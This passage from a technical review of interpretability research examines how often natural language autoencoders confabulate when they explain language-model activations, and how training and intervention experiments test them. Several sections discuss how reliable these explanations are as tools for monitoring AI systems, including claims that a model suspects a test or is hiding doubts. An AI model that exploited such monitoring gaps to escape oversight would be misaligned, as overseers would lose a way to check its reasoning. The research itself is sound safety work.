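The reconstructor might also help separate true claims from false ones, since a claim that does not reflect the activation should contribute little to rebuilding it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring the change in reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. But both trends were noisy, and on a single transcript the change in error only weakly indicated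 which claims were true.

Some of the advantage of true claims may come from claims about the last token. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, a forum post from May 2026, reports generating explanations for 40,000 tokens with the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B. Nearly all had three parts: the kind of document, a quotation from the nearby text with a comment, and a description of the last token. Deleting the description of the last token raised the reconstruction error far more than deleting the other two parts together.

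Verbalizers also tend to get the final token right even when they get little else right. In Zhang and Turner's example, a fitness article breaks off in the middle of the word "exercise". Their verbalizer described it as marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly and disabled people and quoted a sentence that isn't in the article, but it correctly reported that the text ended in "exer". If true claims are often about the last token, deleting them will do more harm on average, even if the reconstructor is no better at recognising truth in the rest of the explanation.

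### Informative explanations made mostly of false claims

Lek and colleagues applied their claim check to the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They also measured how useful the explanations were, using a judge that was given an explanation but not the source text. In 12 classification tasks, the judge answered questions about the source text, such as what its topic, sentiment or tense was, or whether it contained a certain name. In another task, the judge had to pick the true next 32 tokens of the text from ten candidates.

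| Target model | Source properties correct | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of text in those claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

For every model, at least three quarters of the claims failed the check, yet the judge picked the right continuation almost every time. This is possible partly because the judge can answer the questions using only a little of what an explanation contains. Suppose an explanation has ten claims and two are true: the text is a review of a punk record, and its last word is "and". The other eight are invented quotations and band names. Its confabulation rate is 80%, but the two true claims are enough for the judge to identify the topic and reject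 nine candidates about cookery or tax law.

False claims can also be informative. "Kristopher Ellis" is the wrong name, but a judge can infer from it that the passage is in English and contains a person's name, probably a man's. The claim check gives no credit for this. The rate also weights all claims equally, so a verbalizer that lists five wrong guesses at a name adds five errors, while one that doesn't guess adds none.

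If the explanations conveyed only the topic and other coarse cues, they would fail to distinguish two texts that were nearly alike. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar sources that give different answers to the same question. In their illustration, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" differs. The judge answered each question once with no explanation, once with the explanation of the right source, and once with the explanation of the similar one.

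They report results for NLAs they trained themselves by the standard method. With no explanation, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 0.5, which is chance. The right explanation raised this by an average factor of 1.36 to 1.63, depending on the target model, to between 0.68 and 0.82. The twin's explanation lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.20. The explanations therefore contain information about the particular text, although 78% to 84% of their claims failed the source check.

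Other measurements of finished NLAs also give high but varying rates of confabulation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures of Lek and colleagues imply that the text supports about 7% of the released NLA's claims. Zhang and Turner trained their own NLA on the same model with a fifth of the usual number of documents, and their more lenient judge rated 7.6% of its claims as true. Dingeto, using another judge, put the share of false claims at about 75%. When that judge chose the most truthful of five explanations of the same activation, the share fell only to 69%, so the false claims are not just the result of occasional unlucky samples.

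### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto tested whether the reconstruction score could be evidence for the important claims in an explanation, even if many claims are false. The test used the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and the same method as for the template stories. A language model picked out the specific claims that stood out in each explanation, 1,517 in all. For each test, it changed one claim to a false alternative, such as "King Sejong" for "King Jungjong", and left every other word alone. As before, a claim counts as grounded if the change lowers the reconstruction score by more than a threshold.

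The unedited explanations averaged 0.84 on the scale used for the stories. The share of grounded claims was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. At the 0.05 threshold, the reconstruction depended on about 32 of the 1,517 claims. Random variation in the test is unlikely to hide many more, because flips that carried no signal moved the score by less than 0.017 in 95% of cases.

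The first model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68% of its edits. In most of the other cases it also rewrote nearby words, and these extra changes made claims look grounded about seven times as often as they should have. Dingeto took the final figures from a different editor, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time, and discarded the invalid ones.

The 2% figure measures whether the reconstructor's output depends on a claim, not whether the claim is true, and a true claim can fail this test. Suppose an explanation mentions Korea, the Joseon dynasty and King Jungjong. Replacing Jungjong with Sejong, another Joseon king, leaves two other signs that the text is about Korean history, so the reconstruction may hardly change. Each of the three claims could fail the flip test for this reason, even if deleting all three would ruin the reconstruction.

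Dingeto therefore treats the 2% as a lower bound. A control added candidate topics to the explanations and ranked the results by score. It recovered an encoded topic only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at a similar rate, the true share would be about 7.5% instead of 2.1%. This is only a rough guide, since the control used topics and the audit used specific facts, but it suggests that low sensitivity cannot explain the whole result.

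Part of the reason is that the activation contains few specifics. At a single position, probes recovered specific facts from the input with about 6% accuracy after correction for guessing, compared with about 18% for the general meaning. Some details become easier to find in later layers. Dingeto took 316 false claims for which the true value was a single token and applied the model's own output step to its activations. The true value was among the 50 most probable tokens in 0.6% of cases at the layer the NLA reads, and in 10.1% at layer 27. An NLA trained on a later layer might therefore miss fewer details, though it would still miss most of them.

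Larger edits confirm that the content words matter as a group. When Dingeto masked all the content words in an explanation, 4% of the score remained. Masking the function words, such as "the" and "of", left 85%, and replacing words with synonyms left 83%. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on an explanation's general meaning, not its specific facts.

An experiment in *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post from July 2026, appears to support the opposite conclusion. Its author trained an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B and rewrote 400 of its explanations in two ways. In one version, the author replaced every name, number and quotation with another of the same kind, such as Bing Maps with a Stripe payment service and Redmond with Austin. In the other, the author kept these specifics and changed the topics and styles. The first change lowered FVE by 0.219, about half of the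 NLA's total, and the second by only 0.072. On Anthropic's public NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

The two results are compatible if the specific details in an explanation give overlapping information about its subject. If one name is changed, the others still indicate the subject, but changing all of them at once changes the subject. For example, "Bing Maps" and "Redmond" together suggest Microsoft, as do many other pairs of names. The reconstructor could use the names for their general meaning, as Dingeto's account requires, without depending on any one of them.

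The forum post's further conclusion, that false details carry most of the information, does not follow from its finding that about 90% of the NLA's specific claims had no support in the source. The edit changed true and false specifics together, so the true tenth, which may include the quoted final words, could account for much of the drop. The deletion experiment on Opus 4.6 makes this more likely, since true claims mattered more there. Settling the question would require replacing only the false specifics.

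Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstructor ranks a true explanation above a false one. The experiment used a released NLA and 40 conversations. Denamganaï compared the explanation of each conversation's activation with eight explanations from other conversations, and the reconstructor ranked the right one higher in all 320 comparisons. In a harder version, the false explanation was a copy of the right one with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation. The reconstructor ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

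With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, the second result is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance, so it is consistent with no ability. Denamganaï also makes the generous assumption that the verbalizer's own explanation is the true one. If most claims in such explanations are false, many of the comparisons may have been between two falsehoods, and a preference for the original would then show only that the verbalizer's wording suits its reconstructor. The contrast with 320 out of 320 still matters for evaluating NLAs, because an explanation can identify its activation among many others, but a high score on that test is no reason to trust any particular sentence in it.

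### What the source text cannot settle

A language model's activations encode what may come next as well as what the model has read, and a verbalizer doesn't always distinguish the two. A check against the source text can therefore count an explanation as false when it describes what the model may write next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break included a supposed quotation from the text that mentioned a rabbit. A strict judge would count the quotation as false because the text contained no rabbit, but the model then ended the couplet with "a starving rabbit".

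The quotation did not match the text the model had read, but it correctly anticipated what came next, so the activation may well have encoded "rabbit". The *Sillok* claim could be a similar case, since a model that reads about Korean historical records may well predict the name of the most famous ones. Lek and colleagues exclude predictions from their rates, but a judge can exclude only those it recognises as predictions, and a prediction written as a quotation looks like an invention.

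Some unsupported claims can't be excused as expectations of upcoming text. Explanations from the same couplet experiment also refer to an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which never existed and was not about to appear. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it can guess a continuation on its own. Given only a carrot and the words "grab it", many readers would think of a rabbit too. Comparing the explanations with what the model writes next would identify some of the unsupported claims that were good forecasts, but it would not show whether those forecasts came from the activation or from the verbalizer.

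Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check against the text. Denamganaï notes that a transcript can settle only claims about the input, while people who monitor AI systems mostly care about what the model plans or intends. Lek and colleagues' judge therefore does not assess claims about hidden computation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results cover only claims about the input.

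Claims that nobody can verify could be wrong more or less often than claims about the text, even though the same verbalizer writes both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that false claims about the text are a natural reason to worry about the unverifiable ones. A claim that the model suspects a test might be more reliable because it is broad, like a theme, and themes were right more often than details. But anything in the warm-start summaries about the model's reasoning was guesswork, which could make such a claim less reliable. A judge with the full transcript can confirm that the prompt looks like a test, but not that the model suspects it is one.

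## Experiments that change how the explainer is trained

Most claims in the explanations from finished NLAs for open models fail a check against the text, but examining a finished NLA doesn't show which part of its training caused the failures. The verbalizer might have learned to invent details when it was trained on the warm-start summaries, or later, during reconstruction training. Researchers can investigate by changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same.

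### Altering the warm-start summaries

Zhang and Turner trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, changing only the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start. Explanations could be up to 150 tokens long, and reconstruction training lasted about 780 steps.

Every warm-start summary for one NLA ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, in imitation of the Roman senator Cato the Elder. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations, but it stopped completely within 100 steps of reconstruction training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information and took up tokens that could have carried useful information.

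For another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of the summaries, for instance by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Mentions of Carthage disappeared almost as quickly, falling from 9% of explanations after 100 steps to 0.6% after 200. By the end, two explanations in 1,000 mentioned Carthage. Neither expressed affection for it, and one referred to Carthage College.

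So reconstruction training can remove a summary writer's quirks that are unrelated to the text, but it may not remove assumptions that vary with the text. Suppose Claude wrote "the model suspects a test" whenever a prompt looked artificial, whether or not the target model suspected anything. The reconstructor could infer from the phrase that the prompt looked artificial, so training would favor keeping it.

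For their third change, Zhang and Turner made the summaries themselves false. They told Claude to work out which features a model would need to predict the next words, and then to write something related but untrue. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Some details were still true, and Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The table compares the resulting NLA with an ordinary one.

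| Measure | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up reconstructing activations nearly as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were untrue of the text. (Zhang and Turner call such claims "implausible" because nobody knows what the model computed.) Reconstruction training made this NLA slightly more truthful, but the two NLAs still gave different explanations. This is probably partly because the penalty for drifting from the initial style discourages moving away from false descriptions as much as from accurate ones.

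Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true words, especially the quoted last word, may be enough for a good reconstruction even when the explanation contains false text. When they trained an NLA on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, its FVE reached 0.67. A separate experiment on Qwen3-8B, which subtracted a small penalty from the reward for every token written, is consistent with this. One setting shortened the explanations by 28% without lowering FVE, and under much heavier penalties the verbalizer wrote little except the last few words of the input.

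The false claims may also follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about textiles and another about music, the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which topic. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on numbers chosen by another model also picks up that model's preferences for certain animals. The two explanations could both be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

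A reader then asked about using the end of the source text instead of a description for the warm start. One of the researchers tried it with the last 64 tokens. A reconstructor given those tokens had an FVE of 0.81, but the verbalizer was bad at recovering them from the activation, so the full round trip scored 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new baseline NLA. After reconstruction training, both versions scored about 0.67.

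This NLA's explanations imitate the source text. For a passage of Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it wrote a passage in the same antique style about teaching friendship to the young, ending with the source's last words, "it will be better for". The researcher concluded that there are many ways to reconstruct an activation well and that FVE is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true or useful, but warned that this was a quick experiment. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes similar behaviour in a verbalizer whose warm start included predicting nearby tokens. The verbalizer's output was often plausible but mostly guesswork about the surrounding text.

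Zhang and Turner's NLAs all explain one small, fairly old model, and their result might be harder to reproduce with a larger one. But it is enough to rule out a common defence of NLAs, that explanations must be roughly right because the reconstructions are good.

### Training for longer

The ordinary NLA's explanations in these experiments became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no such decline in their NLAs for three Claude models. The explanations' writing quality fell steadily, but their rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Scores rose on all five tests of whether explanations contained the information the researchers expected, though some gains were small. For example, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6.

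Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the flat confabulation rate as evidence that reconstruction training does not directly encourage confabulation. The training also does not reduce it, which is surprising because they found that true claims contribute more to reconstruction than false ones.

Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B and tracked an index that combines two problems:

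index = ½ × (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

R is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support. D is the number of writing defects per explanation, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition. R₀ and D₀ are the values after the warm start, so the index begins at 1. Over training, the index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations are less alarming than they look, because FVE and the index both rise during a run, and two quantities that rise together will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Lek and colleagues leave open whether the link is necessary. Writing defects probably account for most of the rise in the index. The share of failed claims was already about two thirds or more after the warm start and grew by at most 11 percentage points, so R/R₀ cannot have gone far above 1. Writing defects grew by 0.71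 to 1.00 per explanation, to about 1.5, so D/D₀ roughly doubled. This pattern is closer to what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed than the correlations suggest.

The explanations also became more informative. In Lek and colleagues' test with pairs of similar texts, the probability of the correct answer with the right explanation rose from about 0.60–0.67 to 0.68–0.82 during training. With the explanation of the other text in the pair, it fell from 0.22–0.32 to 0.08–0.20. Most of the change came within about 200 updates. The fall was larger than the rise on a logarithmic scale, as we would expect if explanations became more specific, because a specific description of the wrong text misleads more than a vague one.

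Greater specificity could also lower the share of true claims even if the verbalizer gets no worse at either broad or detailed claims. In the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were true. At those rates, 44% of claims would be true if they were split evenly between themes and details, but only 34% would be true if training changed the mix to one quarter themes and three quarters details. To test this, researchers would need to track the accuracy of theme and detail claims separately over training.

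Other differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied much larger models and allowed explanations of up to 500 tokens, while the other two groups set the limit at 150. Claude wrote the warm-start summaries in two studies, and an open Qwen model wrote them in the third. The judges followed different rules for claims they couldn't settle. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

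Bazzani and Mossing found that the effect of longer training depends on what an auditor wants to know. They averaged results from twelve runs, three for each of four versions of the method. All scores improved greatly in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs got worse on a book's period and on mathematical methods, kept improving at revealing secret words and added concepts, and levelled off on a blogger's age and on whether a hint had misled the model.

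Competition for space in the explanation may account for the declines. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that when a score levels off, the explanations may already convey everything the activation contains. Age is hard to infer even from the full text, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, does worse on it than on a book's period. They also suggest that better training on the same objective should help where a score is still rising.

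This may also explain why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only improvement. Their five tests may have covered information that helps reconstruction, and an NLA can keep improving on such tests while it loses other information. A developer who stops training when FVE levels off may therefore get a worse tool for some audits than one who stops after 100 steps.

### Giving the verbalizer more activations

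Training cannot make the verbalizer read a fact from an activation that does not contain it, so Bazzani and Mossing experimented with the verbalizer's input. Their standard NLA reads one activation from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Although they had trained it only on that layer, for six of the twenty models with a secret word it revealed the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an early layer.

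Their multilayer NLA receives 28 activations from the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only the activation from layer 24. This NLA was better than the standard one at revealing the six secret words and at detecting concepts added at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Bazzani and Mossing note that the improvement on added concepts is unsurprising, because the new input includes layer 12.

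Another version adds a small attention layer that compares the current token's activation with those of all earlier tokens, gives more weight to better matches, and passes the weighted sum to the verbalizer as one extra input. This improved the score on a book's period and made little difference to the other scores.

Passing several activations to the verbalizer directly led it to copy more of the source text. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on the activations of twelve consecutive tokens, and its explanations copied an average run of 11.2 tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying is an effective way to reconstruct activations. When they gave a reconstructor only the last twelve tokens of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below this NLA's 0.8. The NLA's scores on the other tests did not drop much, so its explanations still contained information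 beyond the copied text.

Bazzani and Mossing also trained an NLA on both single-token activations and averages of neighbouring activations. This NLA was better than the multilayer NLA at finding added concepts and secret words in wide averages. The best width still depends on the information being sought. The secret word shows up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so it fades as the window widens. By contrast, signs that the model has invented a result become easier to detect as the window widens, until it extends beyond the invented passage.

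Wider inputs give the verbalizer more information but don't ensure that it will mention it. The reward still depends on rebuilding the layer-24 activation at one token, so mentioning a fact from another layer raises the reward only if it helps to rebuild that activation. Bazzani and Mossing tried making the reconstructor rebuild five layers instead of one but saw no clear benefit. Wider inputs also make it harder to tell which layer encodes a fact. If a verbalizer reads 28 layers and mentions France, we can no longer conclude that layer 24 encodes France.

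### Rewarding explanations that help remove noise

Lek and colleagues changed the reward. The usual reward depends only on the average of the activations compatible with an explanation, so a true statement such as "horizontal" can go unrewarded. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and the explanation gets a higher reward if it helps the reconstructor separate the activation from the noise.

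After a fixed rescaling of the activation h, the method mixes it with random noise ε:

x = a·h + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor reads the noisy vector x, the noise level and the explanation, and from its output the researchers calculate an estimate of the noise, ε̂. They repeat this at many noise levels and add up the errors:

reward = −½ × ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here λ is the logarithm of a²/b², the ratio of signal to noise. The integral runs from λ = −8, where x is nearly all noise, to λ = 8, where it is nearly all signal. As before, the verbalizer then learns by comparing several explanations of the same activation, with the same kind of penalty for drifting from its initial style.

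The earlier example with four equally likely activations (right, left, up and down) shows why this helps. Suppose the true activation is right, (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate has turned it into (0.55, 0.5).

| Explanation | Probability of right | Probability of up | Best estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.44 | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
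| "Horizontal" | 0.96 | 0 | (0.91, 0) | 0.008 |

The noisy vector is almost as close to up as to right, so without an explanation the best estimate lies between them. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, and the noisy vector makes left very unlikely, so together they nearly identify the activation.

With almost no noise, the reconstructor can read the activation directly and hardly needs the explanation, while with nothing but noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. Lek and colleagues first scored each explanation at a single random noise level and found that low noise levels barely distinguished the right explanation from a wrong one. In the final version, about 96% of the variation used to rank competing explanations comes from the middle half of the noise range.

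Summing the errors with equal weight in λ also has a theoretical justification. The reward is then a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor's model assigns to the activation given the explanation, up to a term that is the same for every explanation of that activation. This term doesn't affect training, because the verbalizer learns only from differences in reward between explanations of the same activation.

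The reconstructor changes during training, so the researchers score explanations with a running average of its recent weights to keep the reward steady. They also abandoned an earlier reward that compared the true activation with samples the reconstructor generated from noise. Under that reward, FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but the samples became too similar to one another. The reconstructor's model of the possible activations had become worse even though its average reconstruction improved.

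The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary reconstruction training. For each run, it shows the late checkpoint whose explanations were most useful.

| Target model | Training | Source properties correct | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 96.6% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
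| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 96.2% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 96.0% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 95.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of failed claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points and cut writing defects by a third to a half, with almost no loss on the two tests of usefulness shown. On a third test, about whether the model would answer, refuse or seek clarification, the score rose by 2.4 points for Gemma but fell by 2.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for Apertus.

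Even so, at least three in five claims failed the check. During training, the share of failed claims stayed near or below its level after the warm start, so Flow-NLA mainly prevents reconstruction training from making the explanations worse. Lek and colleagues warn that differences in how they ran the models limit how much of the improvement they can attribute to the reward.

The blind spot doesn't fully explain why there were fewer false claims. A verbalizer that can detect only that a review is opinionated may still guess "positive" or "negative" at random. A reconstructor that has adapted to it will treat both guesses as meaning "opinionated", so all three words will help it remove noise equally well. Flow-NLA therefore rewards the verbalizer for conveying this partial information, but it rewards a guess as much as the word "opinionated". Lek and colleagues accept that the new reward can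 still favour unsupported wording, and they treat its effect on confabulation as a question for experiments.

### Rewarding true claims

A more direct approach is to pay the verbalizer for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing did this for 50 steps after the usual 500, using the NLAs that also draw on earlier tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 received the source text, four sampled continuations of up to 40 tokens each, and the eight competing explanations in shuffled order. It gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9, and the researchers added a bonus to the reconstruction reward:

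bonus = 0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

An explanation full of invented claims loses 0.0213 in reward, and one with only specific, correct claims gains the same amount. The bonus still supplied about half of the variation in the total reward, because reconstruction differs little between explanations of the same activation. With the continuations, the judge can credit correct predictions, such as the rabbit in the couplet about a carrot.

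The brief phase substantially improved the accuracy of claims that the judge could check. The only meaningful loss was in detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, probably because these concepts are in the activation but not in the text. A verbalizer that has learned to avoid claims the text doesn't support may leave them out, even though mentioning them would describe the activation correctly. An auditor looking for a belief that the model never expresses could face the same problem.

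Bazzani and Mossing had first penalised false claims throughout training. This also led to fewer false claims, but apparently by making the explanations vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Loyola Chicago and also mentioned UC Berkeley. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

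Some arithmetic shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a safe, general statement earns 0.1. A detail is then worth including only if it has more than a 70% chance of being right, and few details in NLA explanations come close to that. With enough training, the verbalizer will learn to leave such details out. In the 50-step version, the judge's rating of vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, perhaps because the verbalizer had less time to learn this.

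Vagueness is sometimes appropriate. If the activation encodes only that the event is academic and Korean, the vague explanation is more accurate, and the specific one would mislead readers about which university is involved. But a verbalizer can also become vague about things the activation does encode, and the judge cannot distinguish the two cases because it isn't given the activation.

One version of the reward takes less compute because it needs no judge. The forum post that tested swapping names in explanations for Qwen3.6-27B also describes adding a reward term for the share of an explanation's names, numbers and similar details that appear word for word in the source. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% and FVE rose slightly, from 0.413 to 0.419. So for this NLA, many of the false details were not necessary for reconstruction. However, a verbalizer can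 easily raise the share in unhelpful ways, such as copying recent words or leaving out names it is likely to get wrong.

Dingeto tried rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on, without checking them against the text. Two training methods raised the rewarded score, but a separate audit of individual claims found that they were no better grounded than before. The score rose because the verbalizer had learned to merge and repackage its sentences. If an explanation makes the same point in three clauses, deleting one of them changes the reconstruction little, but deleting a single clause that combines all three may ruin it.

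The factuality reward reintroduces labels into training, but they come from a machine judge. Like the labels used to train activation oracles, the judge's scores are based on the text and serve as a proxy for what the activation contains. Lek and colleagues avoided supervision from the source text because it could pull explanations away from information that only the activation can supply. One advantage of the judge's scores over a fixed set of correct answers is that a verbalizer can avoid a penalty by not guessing.

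The judge is also instructed to give neither credit nor blame for claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. For example, an explanation might correctly state that an email is about a broken lamp, then add that the model is hiding its doubts about the customer. The bonus would reward the first claim and ignore the second. Readers might then find the claim about hidden doubts more credible because the rest of the explanation is more accurate, even though nothing in the training tested whether that claim was true.

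## Interventions that test what the model uses

To test a claim about what a model does with information, researchers change an activation and observe whether the output changes.

A model's activations can contain readable information that the model doesn't use, like the customer's country in the broken lamp example. The information may be left over from a finished step, or it may only help predict a later word.

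### Removing information from an activation

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed an early test of use for BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the probe's direction from every activation. For a direction w of length one, the removal is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

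They then trained a new probe on what was left of the activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows four of the six properties they studied. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

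| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could find the beginnings of phrases far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to use that information. The last row is less informative because the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and the random control did nearly as much damage. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

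BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, which made the task easy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin or end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT may therefore have made slight use of phrase boundaries on the harder task, even though they looked useless on the easy one.

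Removing a direction can also remove more than the researcher intended. In the lamp example, suppose that customers in France tend to buy more expensive lamps. A probe for the country may then rely partly on the price, and removing the probe's direction would change the refund even though the model ignores the country. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the removed property as a separate input and retraining the final layer. This restored accuracy for every property except grammatical relations.

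### The Dallas experiment

Removing information can show that it matters, but a good explanation also describes what the model does with it. Šekrst and Geld's standard for testing such an explanation is an experiment from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

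To find candidate steps, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features across all the model's layers. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it approximates a computation instead of reconstructing a single activation. They used it to build an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly each active feature promotes other features and the final answer. In the graph, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" directly.

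The graph describes the transcoder, so at this stage it was only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues grouped and named the features, then changed them inside the original model.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model names something that isn't a capital |
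| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

The last result is hard to explain unless the features stand for a U.S. state. Šekrst and Geld note that an internal state of the network that is active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, those three cities, or large southern cities in general. Looking at when it is active may not settle which. But if it meant "large southern city", we would have no reason to expect that replacing it would produce the capital of California. Suppressing "Dallas" also supports the claim that the model reaches Texas by way of Dallas.

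One limit of the test is that the features belong to the transcoder, as Šekrst and Geld point out. But the answer "Sacramento" comes from Claude itself, and a transcoder that misrepresented Claude would tend to predict effects that don't appear. The method also guarantees some of the effects on other features, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published cases are the successes.

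### Putting reconstructions back into the model

Researchers can also run the model on reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and measure how much its predictions change, without interpreting any features. A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small compared SAE reconstructions with random points at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The residual stream result suggested that SAEs systematically lose information the model needs, so reducing the reconstruction error might not make them more faithful.

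Much of the gap came from the choice of comparison. Random noise spreads evenly over all 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation. If the output depended on only 20 directions, about 2.6% of the noise's squared length would fall in them, and the rest would not affect the output. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE's errors may follow the same pattern.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the original gap and then tested more realistic errors. They shifted each activation by the difference between two others, which were either real or randomly generated with the same overall pattern of variation. These shifts generally disturbed the predictions about as much as SAE errors of the same size, although the match varied by layer. SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size, but they do about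 as much damage as mixing in material from unrelated text, which is a weak standard for something meant to replace the activation.

The damage can be large in absolute terms. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that replacing a model's activations with reconstructions can make it perform like one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Later SAEs reduced it by training on the model's predictions as well as its activations. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction alone for most of the run and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

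loss = ½ × (‖h − ĥ‖² + a · KL)

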